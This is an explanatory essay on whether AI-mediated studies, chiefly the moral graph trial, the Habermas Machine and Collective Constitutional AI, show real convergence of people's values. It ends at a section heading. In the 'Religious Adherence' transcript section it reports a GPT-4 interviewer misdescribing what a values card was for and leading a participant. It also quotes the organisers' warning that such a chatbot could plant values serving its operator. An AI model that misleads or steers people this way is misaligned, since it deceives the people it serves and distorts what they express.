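# Do people agree on which values are wiser? Experiments with moral graphs, AI-written consensus statements and public constitutions

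## What these experiments ask, and what would count as convergence

Since 2023, several research groups have asked people with opposed views how an AI chatbot should behave, or what joint statement they could support on a divisive public question. AI systems interviewed the participants, drafted texts for them to judge, or were later trained on the rules they chose. The groups usually found wide agreement, and some of the organisers concluded that people's values are closer than their politics suggests.

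Abortion is the clearest example. *OpenAI x DFT*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's report on a trial with 500 Americans, describes how participants considered messages that a user might send to ChatGPT, including one from a Christian girl who was thinking of having an abortion and wanted to know what to do. Republicans and Democrats came to agree on the values ChatGPT should use in its reply, although they disagreed about abortion itself.

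These two findings can both be true because they answer different questions. The first is whether abortion is wrong, and the second is what a chatbot should consider when a stranger asks it for advice. The Meaning Alignment Institute says it expects people always to disagree about the exact reply, but finds much more agreement on what it calls a slightly more abstract question, which is what the model should take into account. The choice of question therefore explains some of the result.

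Reported agreement is any agreement that a study measures, whatever produced it. Convergence is the narrower case in which people who start from different values come to endorse the same ones after reflection, learning or discussion. A study can find a great deal of reported agreement without any convergence.

### Holding a value, preferring it, judging it wiser

Most surveys ask which values people hold. The World Values Survey, for instance, asks whether people agree that we depend too much on science and not enough on faith. The results depend heavily on what the survey counts as a value. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) shows this with the abortion message. Someone on the left might state a policy preference, repeat the label "pro-choice", or name an abstract value such as freedom. If pressed, the same person might say that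 a good reply encourages the girl to make her own choice and pushes no other agenda. Someone on the right might start with conservative policies, obedience to a religious leader and "tradition", then say that a good reply helps her find people with more life experience. Although the labels clash, a single reply could do both things.

A preference is a comparison between two values, or two replies, based on which one a person would rather have. Companies already collect such comparisons on a large scale by paying people to choose the better of two chatbot answers, and they train on the choices. A person can prefer one option without having a reason, and the preference doesn't show whether the other option contained a mistake.

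Klingefjord and colleagues define "wiser" this way: a person considers value A wiser than value B in a given context if, once she has learned to choose by A, she no longer needs to choose by B there. A might clarify what really mattered about B, or balance B against other things that matter. In their parenting example, a ten-year-old will not do his homework. Participants agreed that a parent who moves from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity has become wiser, because both values aim at a sense of achievement, and igniting curiosity serves that aim better. They did not consider either igniting curiosity or fostering a healthy family environment wiser than the other. Moving between those two would shift the parent's focus to a different good. A parent could strongly prefer one of them without thinking it wiser.

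Two people with different values can still agree that some other value is wiser, even if neither of them held it to begin with. For example, a Republican who holds value A and a Democrat who holds value B may both judge a third value, C, wiser than A or B. The Meaning Alignment Institute searched its data for this pattern and reports many instances. But people don't always live by the values they judge wiser. A hot-tempered parent may sincerely rank patience above discipline and still keep shouting.

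### Why convergence matters

Much of the interest in convergence comes from an older proposal about very powerful AI. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, suggested that such a system should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. In his simplest illustration, Fred asks for box A because he believes it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would not help him. The AI would extrapolate everyone's wishes in this way and act where they cohere, which means strong agreement that no strong disagreement counters. The strength and clarity of wishes count as well as the number of people who hold them, so a firm wish of 10% of people might offset a weak and confused preference of 60%. Where the extrapolated wishes diverge, the AI should leave options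 open. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, gives the example that nearly everyone might want protection from a machine that turns people into paperclips, but people might never agree on pizza toppings. The AI should provide the protection and leave the toppings alone. In a remark quoted on the Alignment Forum's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* page, Yudkowsky says that "coherent" only marks the parts on which the AI should act, so the name does not imply that people's wishes will agree.

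Nobody can run that extrapolation, but experiments can study one part of it, people's judgments of what is wiser. Yudkowsky holds that an AI could learn what "wiser" means only by looking at these judgments, and the Moral Graph experiment collects them. He also distinguishes wishes that a person would readily accept once someone explained them from wishes that would take long education and argument to accept. The median participant in the American trial finished in 15 minutes, which is long enough to reach at most the first kind. Klingefjord and colleagues do not present their method as a way to carry out his proposal, which they say treats people as black boxes whose wishes a machine has to guess. Their method produces a record of values that anyone can inspect.

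### Three designs and some terms

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word, which enables it to write fluent text. Developers then fine-tune it for a particular job by training it further on a smaller, more specific set of examples or ratings. All three main designs use such models, but at different points.

In Moral Graph Elicitation, a chatbot interviews each participant and writes a values card, a short text listing what the person pays attention to when making choices. Participants then read model-written stories about someone who moved from one value to another and say whether that person became wiser. When participants agree that the person did, the moral graph gets an arrow from the old value to the new one.

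Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine turns the written opinions of a small group into a group statement meant to express what the members have in common. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) ran it with 5,734 participants, who preferred its statements to those of human mediators.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that began with a public vote on rules for a chatbot. Researchers then condensed the results into a constitution, a list of written principles for training a language model.

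A representative sample matches the wider population on the traits the researchers chose, but may not match it on others. The sample for the moral graph matched the United States on age, sex and political affiliation. For the chatbot rules, Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) lists age, gender, income and geography, but not party. This omission matters if the outcome is read as agreement between parties.

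A control group goes through the same steps as the other participants except for the one under test, so a difference in outcome points to that step. For example, *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, reports that in the Habermas Machine experiments disagreement fell in groups with an AI mediator but not in groups without one. Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two comparison studies, with 300 people each, on Polis, an online platform where participants vote on one another's statements. Those studies compared whole procedures, so they can show which one participants trusted more, but not which step of the moral graph process produced the agreement.

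### Where reported agreement can come from

Perhaps the participants agreed all along. Klingefjord and colleagues, who organised the moral graph, favour a similar explanation. They argue that many value conflicts are illusory, because people state a slogan instead of the value behind it, or have different situations in mind. If they are right, the interview uncovers an agreement that already existed. The Meaning Alignment Institute calls this convergence too, but it isn't convergence in the stricter sense, because nobody has changed their mind.

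Another possibility is that reflection changed participants' views. A participant might consider an argument or a stranger's experience and then endorse something she would have rejected an hour earlier. To detect this, researchers need to know what she thought beforehand. Deliberative polls provide that information. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how organisers measure a representative sample's views before and after giving it information and structured discussion.

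The remaining possibility is that the procedure produced the agreement, for example through selection. The Habermas Machine drafts a number of candidate statements, such as 32, and a reward model, trained to predict how much a given person will like a given text, estimates how each group member would rank them. The group sees the statement that wins this simulated election, so a high approval rate partly reflects a successful search for wording that people will approve. The moral graph also leaves out conflicts that no further value resolves, but these occurred only about 4% of the time, too rarely to explain much of the result.

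Persuasion is harder to dismiss. Klingefjord and colleagues wrote their instructions so that the stories would imply a gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a convincing story might sway participants in either direction. Answers may also be biased because some people tend to say yes whatever the question (acquiescence), and some guess which answer the researchers hope for and give it (a demand effect).

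The makers of the Habermas Machine define common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it. By that definition, a group statement can succeed without changing any member's values. Some critics object to the aim of consensus itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with deliberation, because Habermas, the philosopher the machine is named after, did not hold that people should deliberate in order to reach consensus.

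All of this can happen in a single session, and the share of people who endorse a text doesn't show where their agreement came from. A company deciding how its chatbot should answer the girl can use agreement equally well whether it already existed or discussion created it. The source matters more for Yudkowsky's proposal, because support for it would have to come from evidence that learning and reflection narrow real disagreements.

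### Five tests for a claim of convergence

People can converge only if they start out with different views, and researchers have to establish that difference on the same question they ask at the end. Party membership is a weak substitute, because two people who vote differently may have had the same idea of good advice from the start. The Meaning Alignment Institute itself notes that the values of Republicans and Democrats in its interviews differed only slightly, which leaves little room for convergence.

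For a change in answers to count as convergence, participants must also end up closer together. Suppose two people answer 2 and 6 on a seven-point scale before a discussion. If they answer 3 and 7 afterwards, both have shifted but the gap is still 4. If they answer 4 and 5, it has shrunk to 1. A gap can also shrink whatever happens in the discussion, because people who give extreme answers tend to give milder ones the second time. The gap should therefore shrink by more than it does in a control group. It still counts as convergence if only one side moves, but it then matters more who wrote the text that changed their answers.

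A third requirement is that the result stay much the same with another language model, different instructions or a differently phrased question. Transition stories can be tested by writing an equally good story in which a parent moves from curiosity to discipline, and seeing whether readers call that parent wiser too. If they do, they are responding to the writing rather than to the values. Similarly, the Meaning Alignment Institute says that any future use of its method with superintelligent AI requires that the AI be unable to produce moral reasoning that "sounds good" for arbitrary transitions.

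Agreement should also last. A person who endorses a value at the end of a 15-minute session may drop it within a week, or as soon as it requires a sacrifice. Researchers can find out only by contacting participants again, preferably after the value has had consequences. The Meaning Alignment Institute expects satisfaction with its graph to fall once the graph has effects that some people dislike, and Tessler and colleagues leave open whether people would deliberate in good faith when the political stakes are real.

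Finally, the content has to be specific enough to decide cases. The public process for Anthropic's chatbot produced statements such as "The AI should always do the right thing" and "The AI should be fun." People of any politics can vote for the first, because it rules out no reply that they think is right. Tessler and colleagues raise a related concern about their own system, which might settle on short, bland statements when it seeks endorsement from very large groups. The advice to help the girl find people with more life experience is more specific, but one reply that follows it could send her to her pastor and another to a doctor at a clinic. If people who endorsed the advice then split over these two replies along the same lines as before, they still disagree about how to apply it.

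## Interviews that turn opinions into values cards

Moral Graph Elicitation starts with an interview about how ChatGPT should handle a difficult message. Participants later vote only on the values cards these interviews produce, so anything an interview leaves out plays no part in the rest of the process.

In 2023 Klingefjord and colleagues recruited 500 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and had OpenAI's language model GPT-4 interview them. Each participant picked one of three messages that the organisers had chosen to be divisive: the message from the Christian girl considering an abortion, the parent's question about the ten-year-old who will not do his homework, or a user's request for a description of the weapons that rioters carried in the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021.

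### From an opening message to a card

Most people answer the chatbot's first question with a goal, a norm, a rule or a slogan, none of which the organisers would call a value. The organisers follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as criteria that people use in making choices and that are not merely instrumental. Suppose someone choosing a restaurant in which to catch up with a dear friend wants a place that is open and suits an intimate conversation. Opening hours matter only as a means to getting dinner, but intimacy is part of what she cherishes about the friendship, so only the second criterion counts as a value.

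Single words such as "honesty" are too vague for a values card. In a 2024 talk, Klingefjord gave the example of three people who are trying to be honest. One attends to how strong her evidence is, another to how listeners might misread her words, and a third to whether the words feel right in her body as she speaks. They act differently, and the method counts them as holding three different values. The interviewer therefore asks participants what they pay attention to when they choose, and each answer is a candidate attentional policy.

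GPT-4 has four ways to draw out a participant's value. It usually begins by asking what she pays attention to when she makes a choice based on the value she is describing. If she replies with a rule or a slogan, it can ask what good thing the rule is meant to protect. If she has no answer, it can ask about a time in her own life when she lived by that value or a similar one. If she can't think of one, it can ask her to describe someone she admires and say what that person would notice.

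GPT-4 is then instructed to filter the attentional policies by checking that they are "constitutive", meaning that the participant regards attending to them as part of living well and not just as a way to get something else. A separate prompt turns the policies into a card with a title, a short summary and a list. Participants can ask for changes until they are satisfied. In his talk, Klingefjord told the audience to ignore the title and summary, which the model generates, because the list is the important part. Participants see all three, however, so they could judge a card by its title.

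Klingefjord and colleagues report that 97% of participants ended up with a values card, including people who opened with a slogan like "Abortion is murder". The interview evidently rarely breaks down, but that is a modest achievement because GPT-4 had instructions to keep asking questions until it could write a card with confidence. The figure doesn't measure how faithful the cards were.

### One card for several people

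A graph needs values that more than one person holds, so the system merges cards that seem to express the same value, a step the organisers call deduplication. The pool of cards starts empty. When an interview ends, the system drafts a card for the participant. Before showing it to her, the system converts the card's attentional policies into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and looks for nearby cards in the pool. A language model then decides whether any of them expresses the same value. If one does, the participant sees that card instead of her own and answers a question about how well it represents what she cares about. Otherwise, her card joins the pool.

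The written criteria for a match are strict. A person following either card would have to pay attention to exactly the same things. Someone who produced one card would have to feel that the other fully captured what she cares about. The cards must be about equally detailed, and both participants would have to regard any remaining difference as an oversight. Two of these conditions concern what the participants would think, but the model judges whether they hold when cards are matched. The finished pool contained 85 values, about one for every six participants.

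After the process, the organisers showed participants their deduplicated cards, and 95% felt well represented. The organisers believe further adjustments could raise this to 99%. The result suggests that gross errors were rare, since a participant who had talked about mercy and received a card about discipline would presumably have complained. But participants judged only whether a card was acceptable, without their own draft beside it. Most people care about many things, so they can truthfully say that several different cards represent them well. A harder test would be to show participants both cards without saying which was which.

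Participants also saw up to six cards from the pool and selected those that a wise reply to their chosen message would take into account. They selected 38.2% of the cards they saw that were written for the same message, and 38.3% of those written for a different one. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the values generalise to new situations, as they wanted. But the similar rates also suggest that the cards contain little that is specific to the dispute they came from, whether that was about abortion, homework or the Capitol riot. The rates may be similar partly because the system picked cards that resembled the participant's own.

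Deduplication matters for any claim that opponents share a value. If a Republican and a Democrat finish with the same card, each has accepted it, but a model may have classified their two drafts as having the same meaning.

### How participants rated the process

In the survey that followed, 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process. According to the Meaning Alignment Institute, 71% said it had clarified their thinking and 75% gained substantial respect for people across the political divide. Republicans endorsed the values they had submitted and voted for even more strongly than Democrats did.

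The organisers also checked whether people with ideological opening messages felt misrepresented, since they might see the interview as a dishonest attempt to convert them. A language model rated each participant's first response from 1 to 5, giving higher scores to those that echoed political slogans, passed strong judgment on other people's lives or tried to persuade the reader. Klingefjord and colleagues sorted the responses into three groups, from not ideological to very ideological. They found no correlation between a participant's group and their answer to a survey question about whether the values they had submitted and voted for expressed what they care about.

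This is good evidence that not many outspoken participants left feeling tricked, but weaker evidence that their cards were accurate. Nearly everyone agreed with the survey question, which left little variation for ideology to explain. The question also covered two things at once, so a participant who was unhappy with her own card but liked the ones she had voted for could reasonably have answered yes.

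The two comparison runs on Polis each had 300 people, with samples equivalent to the interview sample. One repeated Anthropic's public exercise, with the same invitation to help pick rules for a chatbot and the first 25 of its starting statements. The other asked how ChatGPT should respond to the abortion message, with 25 opening messages from the moral graph interviews as starting statements. The interview process scored higher on every question the organisers considered relevant, including trust in the process and whether people's submissions captured what they care about.

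The second Polis run is more useful because it shows that the interviews' high scores weren't due only to a more engaging topic. But people on Polis began by voting on raw remarks from strangers, while in the interviews a patient listener asked each person about their life and then gave them a well-written summary of what mattered to them. People would probably prefer the interview, whatever the quality of the summary.

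Participants rated other consultations highly too. Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, asked participants about their experience at the end of each online dialogue. Most gave favourable answers: 87% said they had enjoyed the dialogue or found it meaningful, 75% were inclined to trust it, and 79% expected the organisers to make proper use of what they had contributed. The questions differ from those in the moral graph survey, so the percentages can't be compared directly, but they make that survey's figure near 90% less remarkable.

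A randomised experiment gives a better idea of how an interview affects such ratings. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) assigned 181 people to four groups. The groups differed in whether people took a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI system about their lives and their views on work policy, and in whether they explored a display of other participants' positions and recorded experiences. Everyone voted on three proposals, such as a minimum wage of $30 an hour, and the researchers arranged for every decision to go against the participant.

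People who had taken the interview still felt more heard, by about half a standard deviation. They also reported learning more about the topic, although the interviewer only asked for their own beliefs and gave them no information. The interview had no significant effect on most other measures. People who used the display of other people's views were somewhat more likely to say that their stance had shifted, though the evidence for this was weak, but their support for the policies did not measurably change.

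People can therefore feel heard without influencing the result, and they can feel they have learned something from talking about themselves. The 71% who said the moral graph process clarified their thinking may well have been right, but their answers cannot establish that their values changed or that the cards preserved what they meant. Looking at an actual interview helps with those questions.

### A card called "Religious Adherence"

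Klingefjord and colleagues published the full transcript of a conversation with the participant whose first response to the abortion message scored highest for ideology. She wrote that the girl should do what Jesus would want, that life is sacred to God, that the baby feels pain and has a soul, and that an abortion would be murder.

The interviewer acknowledged that the participant saw life as sacred and asked for a personal experience. She replied with the commandment against killing. When the interviewer asked again, she said she had once thought she was pregnant in college, when she was already a Christian, and would have had an abortion because she was more concerned about herself. Since then she had matured in her faith and stopped being pro-choice. She remembered how scared and worried she had been, and said she now thinks about how others would feel.

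The questions then became more leading. The interviewer asked whether these considerations helped her find the right path, and she said they would if she remembered to look to the Bible. It next asked whether consulting the Bible made her feel more confident and more aligned with her values. She said it did, in almost the same words, and the card appeared.

The card was titled "Religious Adherence", and its summary was that ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. Its list had four items: moments when faith guides the user's decisions, a sense of loyalty and blessing in keeping to religious principles, conduct that fits the user's faith, and the consequences of straying from it. The participant had never mentioned loyalty or blessing. GPT-4 may have added them, or the system may have substituted an existing card for hers. The card also left out the unborn child, the fear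 she described and her concern for how others would feel.

She first answered "Yes exactly", but only if the user was a Christian, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith would violate her own. The interviewer told her that the card was specific to her personal values and would not guide ChatGPT's interactions with all users, and that people of other faiths would have their own beliefs respected. She said no, explaining that she could not encourage anyone to follow a false god. The interviewer then asked her to think only about her own interactions with ChatGPT. She agreed, "but only with fellow Christians", and it thanked her for submitting her value. The transcript contains no revised card.

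She had rejected the card's general form twice and accepted it only on a condition that the card does not contain. The interviewer had also misdescribed what the card was for. The Meaning Alignment Institute wanted to build one model for Republicans, Democrats and people around the world, using values with broad consensus, so a card in the shared pool could influence replies to anybody. The study still counted her as having reached a card. If a Muslim participant had endorsed the same text, the pool would have recorded both of them as holding the same value, which she had refused to accept.

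The organisers can partly answer this, because their method attaches values to contexts. The girl in the message is a Christian, so the case meets the participant's condition. Restricting the card to Christian users would have respected the participant's view, but the interviewer didn't offer that change.

### Whether the slogan hid a value

Klingefjord and colleagues count this conversation as a success. They think it uncovered what the participant attends to, and that the card was already "a substantial reduction in ideology". They argue more generally that the reasons behind slogans are easier to share than the slogans themselves. In an example from the Meaning Alignment Institute, someone who says "her body, her choice" may be thinking, but not saying, that people have to live with the decisions they make.

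Klingefjord and colleagues also argue that attentional policies are harder to spread by propaganda. A speech can teach a crowd to repeat a slogan, but people learn what to attend to by living according to a value. The transcript partly supports them. The participant mentioned being frightened in college only because the interviewer kept asking. That memory is much more useful to anyone advising the girl than the participant's opening message was, but the card omitted it.

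On a less favourable reading, the method removed the disagreement by definition. The participant's main claim, that abortion kills someone, was both a description of abortion and a judgment about whether it is permissible. Cards list what a person pays attention to when choosing, so neither fits on one. A card could have included attention to the life of the unborn child, but not the conclusion that abortion is wrong. Two people who attend to the same things will therefore have matching cards even if they reach opposite conclusions.

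The organisers' account of the design lends this reading some support. In *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, published before the trial, the Meaning Alignment Institute writes that "bad values" such as white supremacy are not values by its definition. The chatbot instead looks for a relatable underlying motive, such as protecting one's community. The institute designed the interview to filter out collective goals, and it explains that the model's wording makes it easier for people with different ideologies to embrace the same card. Broad acceptance of the cards is therefore partly a result of the design. A white supremacist and a food bank volunteer could both endorse a card about protecting their community while disagreeing completely about who belongs to it.

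The Meaning Alignment Institute itself warns that the chatbot could "lead the witness" by suggesting cards that don't represent a person's true position, or plant values that serve whoever runs the system. It also says that the process is unsuitable for questions where one side must lose, and that the filtering is acceptable if most problems have solutions that benefit everyone. People disagree about whether abortion advice has such a solution. Someone who believes that a child's life is at stake will not see a reply that leaves the choice open as a benefit to everyone.

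The Meaning Alignment Institute also concedes, in a footnote to its report on the trial, that some rules have no underlying value, and that in those cases the chatbot tends to find something else that matters to the participant. The resulting card may be sincere, but it does not explain why the participant held the rule, and agreement on the card does not resolve the disagreement over the rule.

The two readings lead to different predictions. If a card captures the reason behind a slogan, replies that follow the card should satisfy the person who began with the slogan. If the card just leaves out the disputed claim, she will endorse the card but object to some of the replies. The participant in the transcript came close to testing this when she imagined ChatGPT advising a Muslim, and she objected. One conversation, published because its opening was extreme, can't show how often that would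 happen. The Meaning Alignment Institute planned to generate replies from the cards and ask participants whether the replies expressed the values as intended, which would give a much better estimate.

Varying the interview would also help. A commenter on *New paper on aligning AI with human values*, the forum post that announced the work, asked whether the organisers had data on how sensible changes to the process affect their results. For example, the interviewer could let participants keep a prohibition on their cards. If Republicans and Democrats still accepted each other's cards, the definition of a value could no longer explain their agreement. Other researchers have tested how readily people endorse a model's restatement of their views, which bears on how much a participant's approval of her card means.

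## Votes on which value is wiser: the moral graph

Once participants had approved their values cards, Klingefjord and colleagues asked them to compare values in pairs to help decide which of the 85 values ChatGPT should follow, and recorded the results as arrows in a moral graph. They rejected a simple vote because people live in different circumstances, so the most popular value may suit many of them badly. An average would also, in their words, choose "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge", because it would ignore how people improve their values as they learn.

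### What an arrow means

The organisers define one value as wiser than another in a given context if a person who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other. They take from Charles Taylor the idea that the wiser value can clarify what mattered about the old one, and from the philosopher Ruth Chang the idea that it can balance the old one with other values. For example, honesty and tact often conflict, and *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that respect for the listener could show when each should come first.

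This definition is demanding. The wiser value has to make the old one unnecessary, not just give better results most of the time. But nobody has to settle which theory of ethics is correct, because each move from one value to another needs only its own justification.

Formally, a moral graph is a collection G = (S, C, U, V, E). S is the set of scenarios, such as the message from the Christian girl. C is the set of contexts, short phrases like "When advising someone in distress" that a language model extracts from the scenarios. U is the set of users, V is the set of values on the merged cards, and E is the set of edges, or arrows. The process starts with S and U and produces C, V and E.

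In this formal version, each edge records one user's judgment that one value is wiser than another in a particular context, but an edge in the published graph means that several people who judged the same pair agreed. The definition of "wiser" describes how one person learns, so the organisers needed a separate rule for how many people must agree before an edge appears.

### From discipline to curiosity

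Klingefjord and colleagues tried to convey their definition through stories, which GPT-4 wrote in the background during the trial. It first grouped values that could plausibly be less wise and wiser versions of each other. For a pair of values, it named something meaningful that both were about, explained what moving to the wiser value had clarified about the old one, and worked out how the items on the old card would change. It then turned these notes into a short first-person story.

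The organisers published one example in full, for the context "When motivation is an issue". The old card, "Inspiring Discipline", lists examples of discipline, role models, strategies for instilling discipline, and the sense of achievement it brings. The new card, "Igniting Curiosity", lists moments when the user's eyes light up, signs of genuine curiosity, and opportunities to guide the user towards their passions. GPT-4 gave the cards' shared aim as achievement and personal growth.

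The narrator of the finished story used to rely on routines and role models but often felt exhausted and uninspired. Then a conversation with a friend about astronomy led to hours of eager research that took no discipline or force. The narrator concludes that curiosity can be a more enjoyable and sustainable way to grow and achieve.

Most readers would probably agree that the narrator learned something. But the curiosity card doesn't mention achievement, so GPT-4 supplied the shared aim that makes the move look like a clarification. The story is also about someone pursuing an interest of their own, while the arrow is supposed to help ChatGPT advise the parent of a ten-year-old who won't do his homework. A parent could accept the story and still think her son needs some discipline when long division doesn't interest him. She could easily answer that the narrator became wiser, even though by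 the formal definition she does not consider curiosity wiser, because she still needs the other value.

The organisers acknowledge that the stories make it more likely, but not certain, that participants use "wiser" in the intended sense. They compare the stories to deliberative democracy, in which people hear reasons before they vote, and report that 70.3% of participants agreed they had learned something about other people's values. The stories give voters more to consider than two cards alone, but in a deliberation somebody would normally argue for discipline as well.

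Each participant judged three stories, which the system selected for their similarity to the participant's own value. People therefore voted mostly on moves between values close to their own.

### Two rules for drawing an arrow

The organisers have described the voting rule in two ways. In the paper's version, participants were asked whether the person in the story had become wiser, and could answer yes, no or not sure. An arrow appeared if a majority agreed.

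In its 2023 report, the Meaning Alignment Institute lists four possible answers: the move was an increase in wisdom, a decrease, or a shift to an unrelated or parallel concern, or the participant was unsure. Under the stricter filters it also describes, the organisers discarded an arrow if a substantial minority thought it should point the other way, or if the answers had high entropy. Entropy is zero if everyone gives the same answer and highest if all four answers are equally common. The Institute mentions three tests but lists only these two, and refers readers to the code for details.

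Suppose 15 people judge a story and 8 say the person became wiser. The majority rule adds the arrow. If the other 7 think the person became less wise, the 2023 rule removes it, because nearly half the voters want it reversed. If those 7 instead think the person moved on to a different concern, nobody wants the arrow reversed, but the entropy filter might still remove it because the answers are widely spread. With the paper's simpler answers, the 7 would say no in both cases, so the results wouldn't distinguish them.

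The two accounts also give different numbers of arrows. According to the 2023 report, 71 arrows had enough votes to consider, and the organisers dropped 2 because participants disagreed about the direction. That leaves 69, but the paper reports 100 arrows from the same trial of 500 people. Neither account explains the difference. The majority rule may have accepted more arrows, or the organisers may have counted an arrow once for each context in which it held.

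The figure of 2 in 71 is good evidence that participants rarely wanted to reverse an arrow. It doesn't show how often they rejected a story for other reasons, because it leaves out candidates that failed the entropy filter. It also covers only pairs that GPT-4 picked out as promising. The 85 values form 3,570 possible pairs, and 71 is 2% of them. Many of those pairs combine values from different scenarios and would make odd comparisons, but if the values were spread evenly over the three scenarios, 71 would still be only about 6% of the pairs within scenarios. If two values were in direct conflict and neither looked like an improved version of the other, GPT-4 would probably not have written a story about them, so participants would not have had a chance to disagree.

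### How many votes support each arrow

With three stories each, 500 participants could cast at most 1,500 votes, an average of 15 for each of the 100 arrows. The true average is lower if some votes went to candidate arrows that failed, and popular pairs probably received many more votes than obscure ones. The institute released its data with the report, but neither written account gives vote counts for individual arrows.

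Fifteen votes are too few to establish what Americans think of a move. If 8 of 15 say yes, the share in the wider population could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 75%. Even if 12 say yes, it could be as low as 55%. If participants had flipped coins, half of all candidates with 15 votes would have won a majority, and a general habit of saying yes would give even more candidates a majority. The stricter 2023 filters protect better against this, although how well depends on their thresholds.

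We can therefore be less confident in the individual arrows than in the overall pattern. If most stories won by large margins, the 1,500 votes together would be strong evidence that participants accepted the moves they read about. Klingefjord and colleagues write that participants "overwhelmingly converge" on the direction of the arrows, but they don't publish the overall share of yes votes, which would measure that agreement.

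### How PageRank picks the winners

An arrow compares only two values, so the organisers needed a way to find the wisest value for each context. They used PageRank, which Google's founders developed to rank web pages by the links between them. In a moral graph, a value ranks highly if arrows lead to it from other highly ranked values.

The standard formula for the score of a value v is:

PR(v) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(u)/L(u)

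N is the number of values. The sum covers every value u that has an arrow to v, and L(u) is the number of arrows that leave u. The constant d is usually 0.85. Each value starts with a small equal share and divides 85% of its score equally among its outgoing arrows. If a value has no outgoing arrows, that 85% is usually divided equally among all the values in the graph. Klingefjord and colleagues name PageRank but don't give their settings, so the invented example below uses the usual ones.

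Suppose participants compare five values for motivating a child. Discipline, Rewards and Supervision each have one arrow to Curiosity, and Curiosity has one arrow to Purpose. No arrows point to Discipline, Rewards or Supervision, so each gets only the base score, b. Curiosity gets b plus 85% of those three scores, or 3.55b. Purpose gets b plus 85% of Curiosity's score, or about 4.02b. The five scores add up to 1, so b is about 0.09.

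| Value | Arrows leading to it | Score | Score without the arrow from Curiosity to Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discipline, Rewards, Supervision (each) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Curiosity | 3 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Purpose | 1 | 0.38 | 0.13 |

Purpose ranks first although only one arrow leads to it, because that arrow comes from a value with a high score. If 8 of 15 people voted for that arrow and one of them changed her mind, the majority rule would remove it and Purpose would drop to joint last. Weighting arrows by their votes wouldn't fix this, because the formula divides a value's score among its outgoing arrows. A value with only one outgoing arrow would still pass on 85% of its score, however few people voted for that arrow.

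The organisers want this kind of indirect influence. The Meaning Alignment Institute's original proposal gives an example in which Alice thinks Betty's value is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks the same of Carla's. Alice has in effect called Betty wise on this subject, so it might be reasonable to count Alice as supporting Carla's value too. The paper compares this to hiring for an unusual job by asking everyone for the best person they know and then following the referrals. Following the arrows further might find wiser values, but participants would have endorsed them less directly, so the proposal included an adjustable limit on how far to go.

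The trial fits this argument only loosely. Alice's trust in Betty is a reason to listen to Betty's opinion of Carla, but the arrow from Betty's value to Carla's records a vote by whoever saw that story, and Betty may not have been among them. Alice might also accept the move to Betty's value and reject the next one. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they assume some transitivity, meaning that if B is wiser than A and C is wiser than B, then C is wiser than A. They think it holds for at least one step and call for more research. The institute also warns in its report that the graph could end up biased or bizarre even if each step is sound.

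### One small cycle

A cycle is a set of arrows that leads back to where it began. For example, B is wiser than A, C is wiser than B, and A is wiser than C. The organisers found only one small cycle in the graph and ignored its arrows when they ranked the values. They regard the lack of cycles as a sign of coherence. They think cycles would reveal questions about power, in which one side has to lose and each group votes to protect its interests.

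Cycles can also arise without any conflict of interest. Suppose three voters, all honestly judging wisdom, rank the values from wisest to least wise as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Each voter is consistent, but two of the three place A above B, two place B above C, and two place C above A, so majority votes would produce a cycle.

The lack of cycles is only modest evidence of agreement, because the graph is sparse. If 100 arrows join different pairs of 85 values, they must form at least 16 loops, ignoring direction. If the arrows' directions were random, a loop of three would be a true cycle only one time in four, and a longer loop less often, so there would probably be only a handful of cycles.

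Much of the graph's coherence may also have come from GPT-4, which chose the values to compare and wrote a story arguing for each move from one value to another. If GPT-4 ranked values consistently by wisdom and participants mostly accepted its stories, the graph would have almost no cycles even if participants shared no ranking of their own. Klingefjord and colleagues list this kind of model bias as a limitation.

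They suggest replacing the generated stories with real ones from participants' conversations. This would be a much harder test, because real people change their views in ways that others reject. For example, the participant whose interview produced the "Religious Adherence" card stopped being pro-choice as she matured in her faith. Some participants would have called that a gain in wisdom, and others surely would not. Votes on her story, and on one about a person whose views changed the opposite way, would show whether participants still agree when the change concerns abortion itself.

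### Whether expertise rises to the top

Klingefjord and colleagues hoped that PageRank would rank the values of people with relevant experience highly, without anyone having to choose experts in advance. To test this on the abortion scenario, they used a language model to find interviews in which participants said they had had an abortion or considered one. It found 60, which produced 20 different values. The most common, "Informed Autonomy", came up in 22% of the interviews (about 13). As the researchers added votes from more participants, this value rose to the top of the PageRank ranking. When they ranked values by direct votes instead, its position got slightly worse.

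The comparison shows that PageRank can promote a value that a direct count would not, but it is weak evidence that PageRank finds expertise. The organisers tracked one value, and some value has to reach the top of any ranking. To show that this one rose because of participants' experience, they would need to compare the values common among these participants with equally popular values from everyone else. They write in their abstract that expert values "often" rise, but the paper presents only this one in detail.

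The participants with experience also disagreed about what matters. More than three quarters of their conversations produced a value other than "Informed Autonomy". The "Religious Adherence" participant had once been ready to have an abortion, so she would probably count as an expert by this test too, but her experience led her to a very different value. Calling "Informed Autonomy" the expert value means siding with the largest group of experts.

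### Fair placement or a change of mind

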